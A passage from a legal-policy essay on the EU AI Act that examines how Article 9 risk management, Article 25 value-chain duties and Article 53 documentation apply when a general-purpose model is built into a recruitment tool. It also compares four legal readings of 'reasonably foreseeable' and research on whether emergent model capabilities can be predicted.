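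Point (c) matters most for general-purpose products, and it covers only systems that are not yet high-risk, so paragraph 12 affects who has the Article 9 duty. If the maker's advertising already makes the office assistant high-risk, an employer that uses it to rank applicants has not changed its status, and the maker remains the provider. If the maker has properly excluded recruitment, the employer may become the provider. BSA objects that the Commission would hold the original company responsible for choices that Article 25 assigns to its customers. But Article 25 assigns them to customers only if the system was not already high-risk, which is the point in dispute.

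It is also unclear what an employer must do to "modify the intended purpose". BSA thinks any high-risk use of a general-purpose system is enough, and DLA Piper thinks the user may take on the provider's duties. But a manager who pastes CVs into a chatbot has not altered the documents in which the provider specifies that purpose. If the manager's employer becomes the provider, a small shop may have to carry out the whole Article 9 process for a chatbot it cannot inspect or redesign. If the employer does not become the provider, nobody has to carry out that process. The civil society group CDT Europe asked the Commission to specify when deployers take over a provider's responsibilities, according to CADE Project's *CDT Europe calls for revisions to the European Commission’s draft guidance*. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which it planned for 2026 according to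 MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025), but it does not seem to have published them yet.

The Commission's draft would also classify several AI systems as a single system if they work together for a high-risk purpose and their joint output materially influences decisions about individuals. This includes AI agents that act in linked steps. A module that would be exempt on its own would lose that exemption as part of such a combination. BSA fears that the maker of a harmless component could face high-risk duties because of what another company builds with it. The Commission's stated aim is to stop providers from splitting a high-risk system into parts that look harmless. The final text could pursue that aim without burdening a component maker that had no role in the combination.

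The rule also affects the earlier example of a supermarket that connects the recruitment tool to a web-searching agent. If the two count as one system, the agent is arguably no longer an "other" system under the definition of misuse. The question is then whether the supermarket has substantially modified the tool and taken over the Article 9 duty. But the draft merges systems only for classification, so the start-up should not rely on this argument to ignore the agent.

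### What suppliers have to pass on

Under Article 25(2) of the Act as adopted in 2024, when another company takes over a specific system, the original provider no longer counts as the provider of that system. It must still cooperate closely with the new provider, supply the necessary information and give the technical access and help that the new provider can reasonably expect. This duty does not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one.

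Paragraph 12 and Article 25(2) therefore both benefit a company that clearly rules out high-risk uses. The company avoids Article 9, and it owes no documentation under Article 25(2) to a customer that ignores the exclusion. This is fair to the company, but it means that the customer most in need of information about the system's capabilities has the weakest right to it.

Article 25(4) covers the ordinary case, in which a company knowingly supplies part of a high-risk system. The supplier and the system's provider must specify in a written agreement the information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance that the provider needs to comply fully with the Act. The article exempts companies that release components to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This implies that model providers count as suppliers.

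The start-up could in principle use this agreement to ask whether the model infers health or family status from text, and to require notice when the model changes. But a small company that buys access to a large company's model usually accepts standard terms. Article 25(4) sets the agreement's purpose but not its price or contents. It also lets the AI Office recommend voluntary template terms.

Article 53(1)(b) does not depend on bargaining. It requires the provider of a general-purpose model to keep documentation up to date and make it available to companies that intend to build the model into their systems. The documentation must give those companies "a good understanding of the capabilities and limitations" of the model and enable them to meet their own duties. It must also contain at least the items in Annex XII, which include:

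- the tasks the model is intended to perform and the types of system it can go into
- the acceptable use policies
- how the model can interact with outside hardware and software
- the form and maximum size of its inputs and outputs
- the type and origin of the training data, and how the provider selected it

The minimum list does not include test results. The Act requires detailed evaluation results in the technical documentation of models with systemic risk, but that documentation is for the AI Office and national authorities. A start-up can argue that understanding a model's capabilities well requires seeing how it performed in tests, and that the general duty therefore goes beyond the minimum list. The model's provider can reply that both Article 53(1)(b) and Article 25 protect trade secrets, and that it cannot report on every ability that might matter to some customer.

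Article 53(2) exempts providers of free and open-source models from this duty, unless the model has systemic risk. A start-up that builds on an exempt model can examine the model itself, unlike customers of closed models, but may have little documentation to start with. There is also no technical standard for adequate documentation. According to the European Parliament, the Commission had not yet requested standards on general-purpose models by October 2026.

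### When changing a model makes someone its provider

Many companies change a model before they build on it. If the start-up fine-tunes its model on past job applications, the original provider's documentation will describe a model that the start-up no longer uses.

EUbusiness' *Brussels publishes guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) describes the guidelines on model providers' duties that the Commission published in July 2025. Under these guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes the provider of the modified model if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator for such a change is whether the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

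Training computation is measured in floating-point operations, which are single steps of arithmetic. If the original model took 3 × 10²⁵ operations to train, the threshold is a third of that, or 10²⁵. A fine-tuning run of 10²⁰ operations would use a hundred-thousandth of the threshold. When the modifier does not know the original figure, the Commission sets the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. A company that exceeds the threshold has to document only its own modification.

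The threshold is easy to apply and spares small companies obligations they could not meet. But it is a poor measure of whether a model has gained an unexpected ability, because a small amount of fine-tuning can change what a model does. For example, a model maker might release a general-purpose model, which a specialist firm fine-tunes on personnel files and sells to the start-up that builds the recruitment tool. The specialist firm's fine-tuning is far below the threshold, so the firm has no documentation duty under Article 53(1)(b). It also has no duty under Article 9, because it sells a model rather than a system. Yet it is the company most likely to have introduced the ability to detect pregnancy. The start-up's main protection is the written agreement under Article 25(4).

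Hacker and Holweg (2025), in *The Regulation of Fine-Tuning*, classify technical modifications along a spectrum and match them with different compliance burdens. To separate substantial from insubstantial modifications, they propose combining a computation threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured review of what a change might lead to, including whether it creates or amplifies a risk. They also recommend that companies test the original and modified models jointly, within what they call federated compliance.

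Their test could cover the specialist firm, since a review might show that training a model on personnel files increases the risk of discrimination. The test is also less predictable than the Commission's threshold. A company can calculate how much computation it will use before it starts, but a review covers only the consequences that somebody thinks of. Joint testing would be better at finding unexpected abilities, because comparing the two models can reveal a change that nobody predicted.

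### Whose knowledge counts

To assess the pregnancy risk, someone has to estimate how likely the model is to have the ability, the tool to draw on it, and an employer to then act on the ranking. Each estimate depends on a different company's knowledge. The model maker is best placed to test for the ability, the start-up knows which parts of a CV the tool scores, and the supermarket chain knows how its managers treat the rankings.

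None of the companies in the chain necessarily sees the combined risk. The model maker may find in testing that its model infers personal traits from writing and consider this unremarkable, because it harms nobody in most products. The start-up would see the danger at once but may never hear of the test. It would then leave the ability out of its risk estimate, even though the model maker had measured it.

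Article 9 does not specify who must be able to foresee a risk. The better view is that foreseeability includes whatever the start-up could learn with reasonable effort, by reading the model's documentation, asking its supplier and running its own tests. If only its actual knowledge counted, the start-up would have a reason not to ask its supplier anything. Counting everything the model maker knows would make the start-up responsible for test results it had no means of obtaining, which is hard to reconcile with the word "reasonably". Schuett's proposal on known risks also supports this view, as does Article 25(4), which would have little purpose if a provider could comply fully without its supplier's information.

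If a supplier refuses to answer, the start-up knows it lacks information about a risk it thought to ask about. It can run its own tests for the ability, restrict what the tool sends to the model, or choose another supplier. Because it asked, it would struggle to claim later that the risk was unforeseeable. A start-up that never thought of the question has a stronger defence, unless a competent provider of recruitment software would have asked it.

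A company that makes both the model and the high-risk system cannot blame a supplier for withholding information. The provider is the whole company, so its recruitment product team cannot plausibly claim not to know what its model team has measured. Paragraph 12 would put more companies in this position, because several of the largest model makers also sell general-purpose assistants. If their marketing makes those assistants high-risk, Article 9 will bind the companies that know most about the models' capabilities. But they know less about hiring than the start-up does, and they would have to foresee how thousands of employers might use a product that they did not design for recruitment.

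## Four readings of "reasonably foreseeable"

A company subject to Article 9 has to decide how far to look for risks. No court has yet interpreted "reasonably foreseeable" in the AI Act, so lawyers draw four main readings from older areas of law, where judges have often had to decide what someone should have foreseen.

| Reading | Where it comes from | What it mainly settles |
|---|---|---|
| Cost and benefit | Negligence law and its economic analysis | How much searching is enough |
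| Accessible knowledge | EU product liability law | Which knowledge counts |
| Precaution | EU case law on public health | How strong the evidence has to be |
| Kind of harm | British tort law | How precisely the provider has to describe a risk |

A court could combine the readings because they settle partly different questions. They conflict most over the cost of a test, which is central to the cost-benefit reading but irrelevant in product liability law.

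### Cost and benefit

In negligence law, reasonable care is roughly the care that a prudent person would take against a probable danger. Economists have turned this into a rule that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent. The best-known version comes from a 1947 American case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor, in which Judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution with the probability of an accident multiplied by the loss.

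Searching for risks is also a precaution, so on this reading of Article 9, a provider has to keep looking until another euro spent on searching is expected to avert less than a euro of harm. Suppose the start-up that makes the recruitment tool is considering a €50,000 test that might avert €5 million of harm. The test breaks even if its chance of averting that harm is 1%. At 2%, it is worth €100,000 (0.02 × €5 million) and the start-up should run it. At 0.5%, it is worth €25,000 and the start-up may skip it.

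The €5 million has to include harm to applicants and employers as well as the start-up's own losses, which may be small if nobody finds out what the tool is doing. The rule also applies to each additional test, not to the whole budget. If a second €50,000 test would mostly repeat the first and avert only another €30,000 of harm, the start-up can stop after one, even though the two tests together would avert more harm than they cost.

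*Acceptable risks in Europe's proposed AI Act* (Fraser and Bello y Villarino, 2023) argued for a standard of this kind while the Act was still under negotiation. The paper is mainly about how far providers must reduce risks, but much of its argument also applies to finding them. The Commission's draft called for reducing risks "as far as possible", which left no room for considering cost. Fraser and Bello y Villarino considered this unworkable and expected companies to stop at an arbitrary point. A test of reasonableness, they argued, would make companies state the costs and benefits openly. The legal scholar Johanna Chamberlain has also connected Article 9 with tort law.

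The final Act gives this reading some support. It dropped "as far as possible", added "reasonably" to the duty to identify risks, and lists support for innovation among its purposes in Article 1. But Article 9(5) replaced "as far as possible" with "as far as technically feasible", which does not mention cost either.

Ebers (2024), in *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, a paper supported by the technology industry group CCIA Europe, objects that the Act contains no analysis of risks against benefits and hopes that guidelines and standards can supply one. The lack of such an analysis counts strongly against a provider that wants to excuse a dangerous product because it is useful. It counts less against the rule for searching, because the start-up can work out whether a test is worth its price without deciding whether recruitment software is good for society.

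The formula is harder to apply to fundamental rights. Ebers points out that an activity either violates a right or does not, and that calculations for society as a whole can hide grave harm to individuals. Suppose a €50,000 test would certainly prevent the tool from rejecting three pregnant applicants, each of whom would lose €10,000 in wages. The test would avert only €30,000 of measurable harm, so under the formula the start-up could skip it, even though this would result in three cases of illegal discrimination. Supporters of the economic reading accept that nobody can put a reliable price on every right. They propose a hybrid in which the provider calculates what it can, explains the rest in writing, and has its management make the value judgments.

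The formula also needs a probability, which an unknown capability does not have. The 2% in the example might combine a 10% chance that the model can detect pregnancy, a 40% chance that the test would reveal this, and a 50% chance that the start-up could then prevent the harm (0.1 × 0.4 × 0.5). If the first chance is only 2.5%, the result falls to 0.5% and the test is no longer worth its price. The start-up can learn from experience how good its tests and remedies are, but it can only guess whether the model has the ability, and it won't make that guess if nobody there has thought of the possibility. The formula works only for what Ebers calls risks, which have probabilities. Ebers separates these from uncertainties, which nobody can quantify, and "unknown unknowns", of which nobody is aware.

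Supporters can reply that the start-up can estimate the value of open-ended testing without knowing what it will find. If 20 rounds of such testing on similar tools uncovered two harmful abilities, and catching each one averted €1 million of harm, another round is worth about €100,000. This is a good way to set an ordinary testing budget if the next model resembles the earlier ones. It does not help much with rare catastrophes. A €50,000 test is worth running against a €5 billion harm if it has more than a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting it, and 20 rounds are too few to show whether the chance is above or below that.

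### Accessible knowledge

Product liability law avoids these guesses by relying on existing knowledge. Under the EU's 1985 Product Liability Directive, a producer must compensate people for harm from a defective product even if it took every care. In *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), an English case excerpted in Legal Guide's *Product Liability II*, both sides agreed that this liability was strict but not absolute. Under the main exception, the development risks defence, a producer avoids liability if it proves that the scientific and technical knowledge available when it put the product into circulation would not have enabled anyone to discover the defect.

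The leading case is the European Court of Justice's *Commission of the European Communities v United Kingdom* (1997). The British statute referred to what a producer of similar products "might be expected to have discovered", and the Commission complained that this turned strict liability into liability for negligence. The Court dismissed the complaint, partly because the Commission could not name a British judgment that had applied the statute that way. But the Court described the defence in demanding terms, under which the relevant knowledge includes the most advanced research and not only the usual practice of the producer's industry. The law presumes that the producer had this knowledge, whatever it actually knew.

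The Court added one limit, that the knowledge must have been accessible at the time, and left the details to national courts. Giuseppe Tesauro, the Advocate General who advised the Court, thought a European producer could be expected to know of a study in an international English-language journal, but not of one published in Chinese in a local Manchurian journal. Machine translation has since made that example less persuasive.

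If Article 9 followed the same test, a risk would be foreseeable whenever the most advanced accessible knowledge reveals it. The start-up could not defend itself by showing that no other recruitment company tests for pregnancy detection. Its defence might fail even if nobody had ever found the ability in its model, because the defence depends on whether existing knowledge would have enabled someone to discover the defect. The ability was discoverable on the day of release if a published testing method would have revealed it. A result in the model maker's confidential files is less likely to count as accessible.

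*A v National Blood Authority* shows how strict this can be. The claimants had caught hepatitis C from transfusions. The suppliers knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags did. The judge held that the defence failed because the risk was known. By analogy, a provider that knows language models can infer a person's health from their writing could not excuse itself by saying it had no means of checking whether its own model can.

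This reading has a practical advantage over the cost-benefit formula because a judge can more easily find out what researchers had published by a certain date than decide what probability a company should have assigned to something it had not thought of.

The main obstacle to this reading is the Act's wording. The development risks defence does not contain the word "reasonably", and Article 8 of the AI Act requires providers to take into account the "generally acknowledged state of the art", which is a lower standard than the most advanced knowledge. The two laws also have different purposes. Product liability law determines who pays for an accident, and often makes careful companies pay, so it can't serve as a model for deciding how careful a company has to be.

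A defender can answer that accessible knowledge limits what a provider may have to know, and that "reasonably" determines how much of it the provider has to work through. Schuett's proposal that the effort should grow with the potential harm fits this answer well. A company whose tool ranks applicants for supermarket jobs could rely mostly on established tests, while one whose system controls a power grid would have to follow recent research closely. This reading is less exact than the Court's test for the defence, but it makes neither "reasonably" nor "generally acknowledged" redundant.

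*Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces the 1985 Directive for products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026, and it expressly covers software. When courts decide whether a product is defective, they must consider its ability to keep learning or acquire new features after release, and the reasonably foreseeable effects of other products that people can be expected to use with it.

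The new Directive keeps the development risks defence, but a court can now also consider what became discoverable after release, while the product was still within the manufacturer's control. That includes any time when the manufacturer can supply software updates. If the start-up can still update its tool two years after release, a testing method published in the second year may defeat its defence.

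Article 18 of the European Union's new Directive also lets member states remove the defence. They may keep existing national rules that exclude it, or introduce such rules for specific categories of products if the rules are proportionate and justified by the public interest. Finland and Luxembourg excluded it under the old Directive. Where the defence does not exist, a manufacturer can be liable for harm from an ability that nobody could have discovered.

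The Directive would do little for the rejected applicants in the recruitment example, because it covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data, but not discrimination as such. It matters more for AI in medical devices or machinery, where the same failure may breach Article 9 and injure someone. If a claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that injury, courts must presume the product was defective. If courts count Article 9 as such a requirement, its meaning will also affect who receives compensation.

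### Precaution

In December 1998 the Council of the EU banned four antibiotics that farmers added to animal feed to promote growth. It feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and that the resistance would spread to people, leaving doctors with fewer effective drugs. Pfizer, the only producer of one of the four, virginiamycin, challenged the ban. *The Precautionary Principle* (Segnana, 2002) recounts that the EU's own scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, the country that first raised concerns about the drug. The EU's Court of First Instance upheld the ban in *Pfizer v Council* (Case T-13/99), although nobody had established that the danger was real or how serious it would be.

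According to the judgment, a public authority does not have to wait for conclusive evidence before it protects people's health. But it may not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk, founded on mere conjecture". It needs a scientific assessment as thorough as the circumstances allow. In *Alpharma Inc. v Council of the European Union* (2002), decided the same day, the Court of First Instance upheld the ban on another of the antibiotics even though the Commission had not consulted the scientific committee about it. Segnana explains that the committee's opinions on the other drugs and reports on antibiotic resistance in general were enough.

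This reading would make a risk foreseeable under Article 9 once there is serious but incomplete evidence for it. Suppose researchers have shown that several language models can detect pregnancy from writing, but nobody has examined the one in the start-up's tool. The start-up would have to treat the risk as foreseeable, because evidence about similar products can be enough, as it was in *Alpharma*. Merely supposing that any model might have some harmful ability would be conjecture.

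This reading is attractive because it does not need a probability. It also suits harms that are hard to undo. The judges in *Pfizer* stressed that resistance to antibiotics is virtually irreversible, and that the principle would be pointless if authorities had to wait for the harm to happen.

But *Pfizer* concerned what a public authority may do, not what a company must do. The judges gave the EU institutions broad discretion because deciding how much risk society should accept is a political task, and companies have no mandate for it. *Fact or Fiction*, an article about a later judgment on pesticides, also discusses what the precautionary principle requires of the legislature. Article 9 doesn't mention precaution. *Risk Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* describes the Act's bans on biometric mass surveillance as precautionary, and one could argue that lawmakers applied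 precaution only in the bans and chose ordinary risk management for everything they allowed.

The best reply is that a legislature can act on the principle by imposing duties on companies. EU pesticide law does this by requiring applicants for approval to show that a substance is safe. Article 9 is much weaker, since most providers assess their own systems and nobody has to approve the risk file. Precaution therefore seems more useful for helping the authorities that enforce the Act decide whether to order measures against a suspected danger than for defining the provider's duty.

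One rule from *Pfizer* would be easy to apply to companies, though. An EU institution that rejects its scientific committee's opinion must give specific reasons that are at least as scientifically rigorous as the opinion. A regulator could expect the same of a provider that dismisses a warning from an outside tester.

### Kind of harm

In 1951 the ship *Wagon Mound* spilled furnace oil into Sydney Harbour. The oil drifted to a wharf where men were welding, and molten metal set fire to cotton waste floating in it, starting a fire that badly damaged the wharf. The trial judge found that the company operating the ship could not reasonably have known that this oil would burn on water, though it should have expected the oil to foul the wharf. In 1961 the Privy Council in London, which then heard appeals from Australia, decided that the company did not have to pay for the fire damage because it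 was a different kind of harm from the fouling the company should have foreseen.

In *Hughes v Lord Advocate*, a Scottish case from 1963, the House of Lords reached the opposite result. Post Office workers had left a manhole open under a tent with paraffin lamps around it. An eight-year-old boy was playing there when a lamp fell into the hole and caused an explosion, which burned him severely. The explosion was unforeseeable, but anyone could foresee that a child might burn himself on a paraffin lamp. The House of Lords held that the foreseeable risk of burns was enough for liability.

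If Article 9 works in the same way, a provider has to foresee the type of harm but not how it comes about. Discrimination would be the expected harm, and the model's ability to detect pregnancy from phrasing would be an unexpected way of causing it, like the explosion. The Act allows this reading because its definition of risk does not mention how the harm comes about.

The difficulty is deciding how broadly to describe the harm. In *Doughty v Turner*, a 1964 English case, a worker let a lid slip into a bath of molten chemicals. A splash was foreseeable, but the lid instead reacted with the liquid, which erupted shortly afterwards and burned a man standing nearby. His injuries were as foreseeable as the boy's in *Hughes* if described simply as burns, but the Court of Appeal treated the eruption as a different kind of accident and rejected his claim. If harm is described broadly enough, every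 harm from an AI system is foreseeable, since any of them will affect health, safety or fundamental rights, and the words "reasonably foreseeable" would exclude nothing.

A sensible limit is to describe the harm precisely enough for the provider to act on it. "The tool may discriminate" is too vague to lead to any particular test, but "the tool may give pregnant applicants lower scores because of something in their CVs" is specific enough for the provider to compare matched CVs and restrict what the scoring stage receives. This precision also answers the objection that a provider could hardly design the "targeted" measures Article 9 calls for without some idea of the cause.

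British tort law is only an analogy here. It doesn't bind the EU's Court of Justice, and these cases concern how much a careless defendant has to pay after an accident, whereas Article 9 sets out what a provider must look for beforehand. The distinction between a harm and the route to it is still useful in both situations, and this reading deals more directly than the others with an unexpected capability that leads to a familiar harm.

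The *Wagon Mound* fire led to a second case, which the Privy Council decided the opposite way in 1966. The owners of two damaged ships brought different evidence, which showed that a competent engineer would have known of a small risk of fire. Stopping the spill would have cost nothing, so the operator had no good reason to ignore even a small risk. The judges thus considered the cost of prevention when deciding foreseeability. By the same reasoning, the start-up would find it hard to justify ignoring an unlikely ability if a few matched CVs would reveal it.

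### The example of medical devices

Article 9 closely resembles part of the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017, which requires manufacturers to identify "known and foreseeable hazards", evaluate the risks of intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and take account of what they learn after release. Many manufacturers follow ISO 14971, the international standard on risk management for medical devices. Its definition of reasonably foreseeable misuse includes the phrase "readily predictable human behaviour", which also appears in Recital 65 of the AI Act. The phrase is therefore ordinary safety vocabulary, and its use in the recital is weak evidence that lawmakers wanted to narrow Article 9.

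Fraser and Bello y Villarino relate that the European Commission objected to ISO 14971 in 2010 because the standard let manufacturers weigh costs when deciding how far to reduce a risk. The 2012 European edition required risk reduction "without there being room for economic considerations". The bodies that certify devices then reported uncertainty about when manufacturers could stop reducing risk, and some consultants advised clients to keep their economic analysis in a separate document. This is good evidence that companies will consider costs whether or not the law lets them, and that a regulator learns more if they can do it openly.

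The 2017 medical-device regulation requires manufacturers to reduce risks as far as possible without worsening the benefit-risk ratio, so they can weigh a device's benefits. Ebers notes that this rule might permit an opaque but accurate diagnostic system, and that it is unclear whether the AI Act, which can apply to the same device, allows the same trade-off. Lawmakers had this rule available as a model and left benefits out of Article 9. The omission counts against weighing a system's usefulness when judging whether its risks are acceptable. It is weaker evidence about how much a provider must spend on looking for risks, because medical-device law does not settle that either.

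### Judging foresight after the harm

A court may have to apply any of these readings after something has gone wrong. In 1975 the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff gave people an account of a little-known 19th-century war and asked how likely various outcomes had been. People who were told that a particular outcome had occurred rated it as more likely than people who weren't told, an effect called hindsight bias. A related effect, outcome bias, is that people judge a decision more harshly if it turns out badly, even when the person who made it had the same information. In experiments that Jonathan Baron and John Hershey published in 1988, people rated a doctor's decision to operate as worse if the patient died.

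Unexpected capabilities are especially likely to cause hindsight bias. Suppose a careful start-up could think of 200 unusual abilities, each of which its model has a 1% chance of having. If they are independent, there is an 87% chance that the model has at least one of them (1 − 0.99²⁰⁰). Testing for all 200 at €50,000 each would cost €10 million. After one of the abilities has harmed somebody, the court will see only that ability, and a €50,000 test for it will look like an obvious precaution. Judges may also find it hard to believe that nobody could foresee a very serious harm, particularly if they don't know how developers build and test models.

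Some lawyers therefore propose to borrow the business judgment rule from company law. American courts developed it to protect directors whose decisions turn out badly, and many other countries have adopted a version. Courts do not second-guess a director who acted in good faith, on adequate information and in the company's interest. Under Article 9, regulators and courts would similarly review how the provider reached its decision instead of judging the decision by its outcome. They would check what information the provider gathered, who was responsible, and whether its documents explain its choices. A provider that picked only the tests its tool was sure to pass would not have acted in good faith.

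The proposal benefits honest providers. A provider that knows a court will blame it for any accident may give up a useful product or stop writing down its doubts. If the court looks mainly at the provider's process, a detailed record of the options considered and rejected works in the provider's favour.

But directors receive this protection because they take risks with money that shareholders chose to invest. Job applicants did not choose the start-up's tool and get no share of its profits. The rule also covers business decisions but not failures to obey the law, and Article 9 makes risk management a legal duty. Article 9(5) requires the remaining risk to be acceptable, however careful the process was.

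Montagnani and Passador (2026), in *Fiduciary Duties and Business Judgment Rule 2.0 in the EU AI Act*, go further and argue that the Act weakens the case for deference within company law. The Act creates expectations of oversight, traceable decisions and advance risk assessment, although it does not regulate boards directly. If they are right, it would be odd to use the business judgment rule to interpret the Act leniently, because the Act undermines that rule.

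A court that reviews the process must still interpret "reasonably foreseeable". To decide whether the start-up had adequate information, it must decide how many tests the start-up should have run and which research it should have read. A start-up that never considered what its model could infer from a CV may still have orderly records. Deference is much easier to justify where the provider identified a possible ability, investigated it and made a defensible mistake about its probability than where the provider did not look.

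Courts can also reduce hindsight bias without deferring to the provider. They could give independent experts the file as it stood on the release date, without telling them what went wrong, and ask which risks they would have added.

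## How predictable capabilities are as models are scaled up

All four readings of "reasonably foreseeable" depend on what a company could have known before release. Developers can predict a larger model's training loss very accurately before they train it. They are much worse at predicting what the model will be able to do, especially on tasks that take many steps.

### Training loss

Training loss measures how badly a model predicts the next word, or part of a word, in a text. If the model gives the actual next word a probability of 25%, its loss for that word is −ln 0.25, or about 1.39. At 50%, the loss is about 0.69. Developers average the loss over a very large amount of text.

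As developers use more computation, the average falls along a smooth curve known as a power law:

L(C) = E + a × C^(−b)

L is the loss and C is the amount of computation. Developers estimate the constants a, b and E from small training runs. E is the loss that would remain however much computation they used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. OpenAI's first version of the curve, from 2020, omitted E, and its b was about 0.05. With those values, each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or about 0.89, which cuts it by about 11%.

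Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) note in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that such curves hold across training runs in which the largest used more than ten million times as much computation as the smallest. In 2023 OpenAI reported that it had predicted GPT-4's final loss from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's computation.

Such a prediction would be of little use to the start-up that makes the recruitment tool. The start-up needs to know whether a model can infer pregnancy from a CV, and it can't tell that from a fall in the average loss from 2.0 to 1.8.

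### The claim of emergence

Wei and colleagues popularised the term "emergent" for abilities that only larger models have, and concluded that nobody could predict them by extrapolating from smaller models. As model size increases, the score stays close to random guessing over a wide range and then rises well above it. They listed dozens of examples, all from models that are long obsolete.

One example was arithmetic with two- and three-digit numbers. Models in OpenAI's GPT-3 family scored close to zero until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations. Google's LaMDA models needed about 10²³, five times as many. The threshold for the same task therefore varied between model families, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower it.

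Another example is Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than guessing when it saw only one worked example. OpenAI's researchers suspected that the model's design was the cause and suggested training a model of similar size that reads text in both directions. Google later trained PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, with 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations. PaLM beat random guessing, so greater scale was enough without a change in basic design. A provider should therefore be careful about ruling out an ability in its next model just because experts have explained why the current one lacks it.

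Abilities that fit the definition of emergent might still be predictable, because a score can stay flat while something else about the model improves, and a forecaster could track that instead. Wei and colleagues tested this on six tasks by measuring the loss on the correct answers. The loss was already falling in small models whose scores were at chance level, but the researchers could not use it to predict the model size at which the scores would rise.

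### Strict scoring and apparent jumps

In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford University argued that many of these jumps came from how the tests were scored. Many tests give full marks for an exactly correct answer and nothing for any other, so a model that gets four digits of a five-digit sum right scores the same as one that produces nonsense. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports that when the Stanford researchers plotted the results using measures that give partial credit, most of the curves became smooth.

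*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains the mechanism using a hidden score that grows with the logarithm of a model's size and a test that shows only whether the score exceeds a threshold. Suppose four models, each ten times as large as the one before, have hidden scores of 25, 35, 45 and 55, and the pass mark is 50. The first three models get the same failing result and the fourth passes, although the score rises by 10 points each time.

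Long tasks produce the same effect without a pass mark. If a task has 20 steps, each step succeeds with probability p, and one failure ruins the whole, then the whole task succeeds with probability p²⁰:

| Success rate per step | Success rate for all 20 steps |
|---|---|
| 80% | 1% |
| 90% | 12% |
| 95% | 36% |
| 99% | 82% |

Between the first row and the last, the success rate per step rises by about a quarter, while the rate for the whole task rises about seventyfold. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and equally hard and that the model can't go back and fix a mistake, so real tasks follow it only roughly. If a model succeeds at 80% of steps, someone who tests it on the whole task ten times has an 89% chance of seeing no successes and could easily conclude that the model lacks the ability.

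Schaeffer and colleagues' argument means that a developer who scores the separate steps can often predict an ability before it appears. But the legal problem remains, because harm often depends on completing the whole task. A break-in to a company's network that fails at step 18 may do some damage, but the attacker doesn't get what they wanted. In such cases, the strict score that Schaeffer and colleagues criticise measures the danger better than the smooth one.

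Everyday products have thresholds too. Suppose each new version of the recruitment tool's model subtracts slightly more from an applicant's score for signs of pregnancy. The deduction doesn't affect the outcome for an applicant until it takes her below the cut-off for the shortlist, and then she loses the interview.

Even when a model's success rate on individual steps improves smoothly with scale, that trend gives only a rough forecast of its success on a whole task. If a developer predicts 95% per step and could be wrong by two percentage points either way, the success rate for a 20-step task could be anywhere from 23% to 54%.

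*Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey of the debate, discusses whether an ability is emergent if it jumps on a pass-or-fail measure but grows steadily on a finer one. For a provider, the answer matters less than whether anyone recorded the finer measure before release.

### Jumps that remain under smoother measures

Schaeffer and colleagues accepted that some jumps might be real, and later experiments found possible examples. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training on two large sets of multiple-choice exam questions. They recorded the probability each model gave to the correct answer, which can rise gradually even while the model is still choosing the wrong one. They also used the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities.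 Both measures stayed flat until the training loss fell below a certain level and then improved, as accuracy did.

*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) suggests that chance in training also makes capabilities hard to predict. Software sets a model's initial numbers at random before training. When the researchers trained models to add long numbers and changed only this random starting point, the results fell into two clusters instead of spreading around an average. The clusters remained when the researchers replaced exact-match scoring with a continuous measure. These were small models on an artificial task, so the result may not carry over to commercial ones. If it does, a developer that knew everything about its training plan could still give only a probability that the finished model will have a particular ability.

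Researchers also disagree about what these abilities are. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute supposedly emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and learning from the examples in a prompt. This explanation may well be right, but it would have helped a provider predict these abilities only if someone had already worked out what the combination could do.

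### Predicting particular abilities

OpenAI made an early attempt at such forecasts with GPT-4. It predicted the model's success rate on a subset of short programming problems from the results of models that used at most a thousandth of the computation. It also described a reasoning task on which earlier models had become worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend. Extrapolating from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted a further decline.

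Training a series of models to establish a trend is expensive, so Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used about 100 existing public models. They reduced each model's results on standard tests to a few underlying measures of ability. Within a family of models, these measures rose steadily with the logarithm of computation, although some families used computation more efficiently than others. They then fitted S-shaped curves relating these measures to performance on harder tasks, and checked the curves against stronger models left out of the fit. Several supposedly emergent abilities followed the curves closely, and results on simpler tests predicted how well GPT-4 would perform as an agent.

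This is the best evidence that emergent abilities are more predictable than they look. However, the method requires somebody to write a test for the ability and run it on weaker models first. The evidence also comes from the models of its time, and a new training method could change how scores on the standard tests relate to performance on the harder tasks.

In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, tried to predict abilities that current models did not yet show. They found that fine-tuning a small model on a task makes the ability appear at a smaller scale. They fine-tuned small models on varying amounts of data to estimate how large a model without fine-tuning would have to be to score above chance. They tried this on four standard tests, covering exam questions, arithmetic word problems, common sense and grammar. In some cases they correctly predicted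 whether models trained with up to four times as much computation would have the ability.

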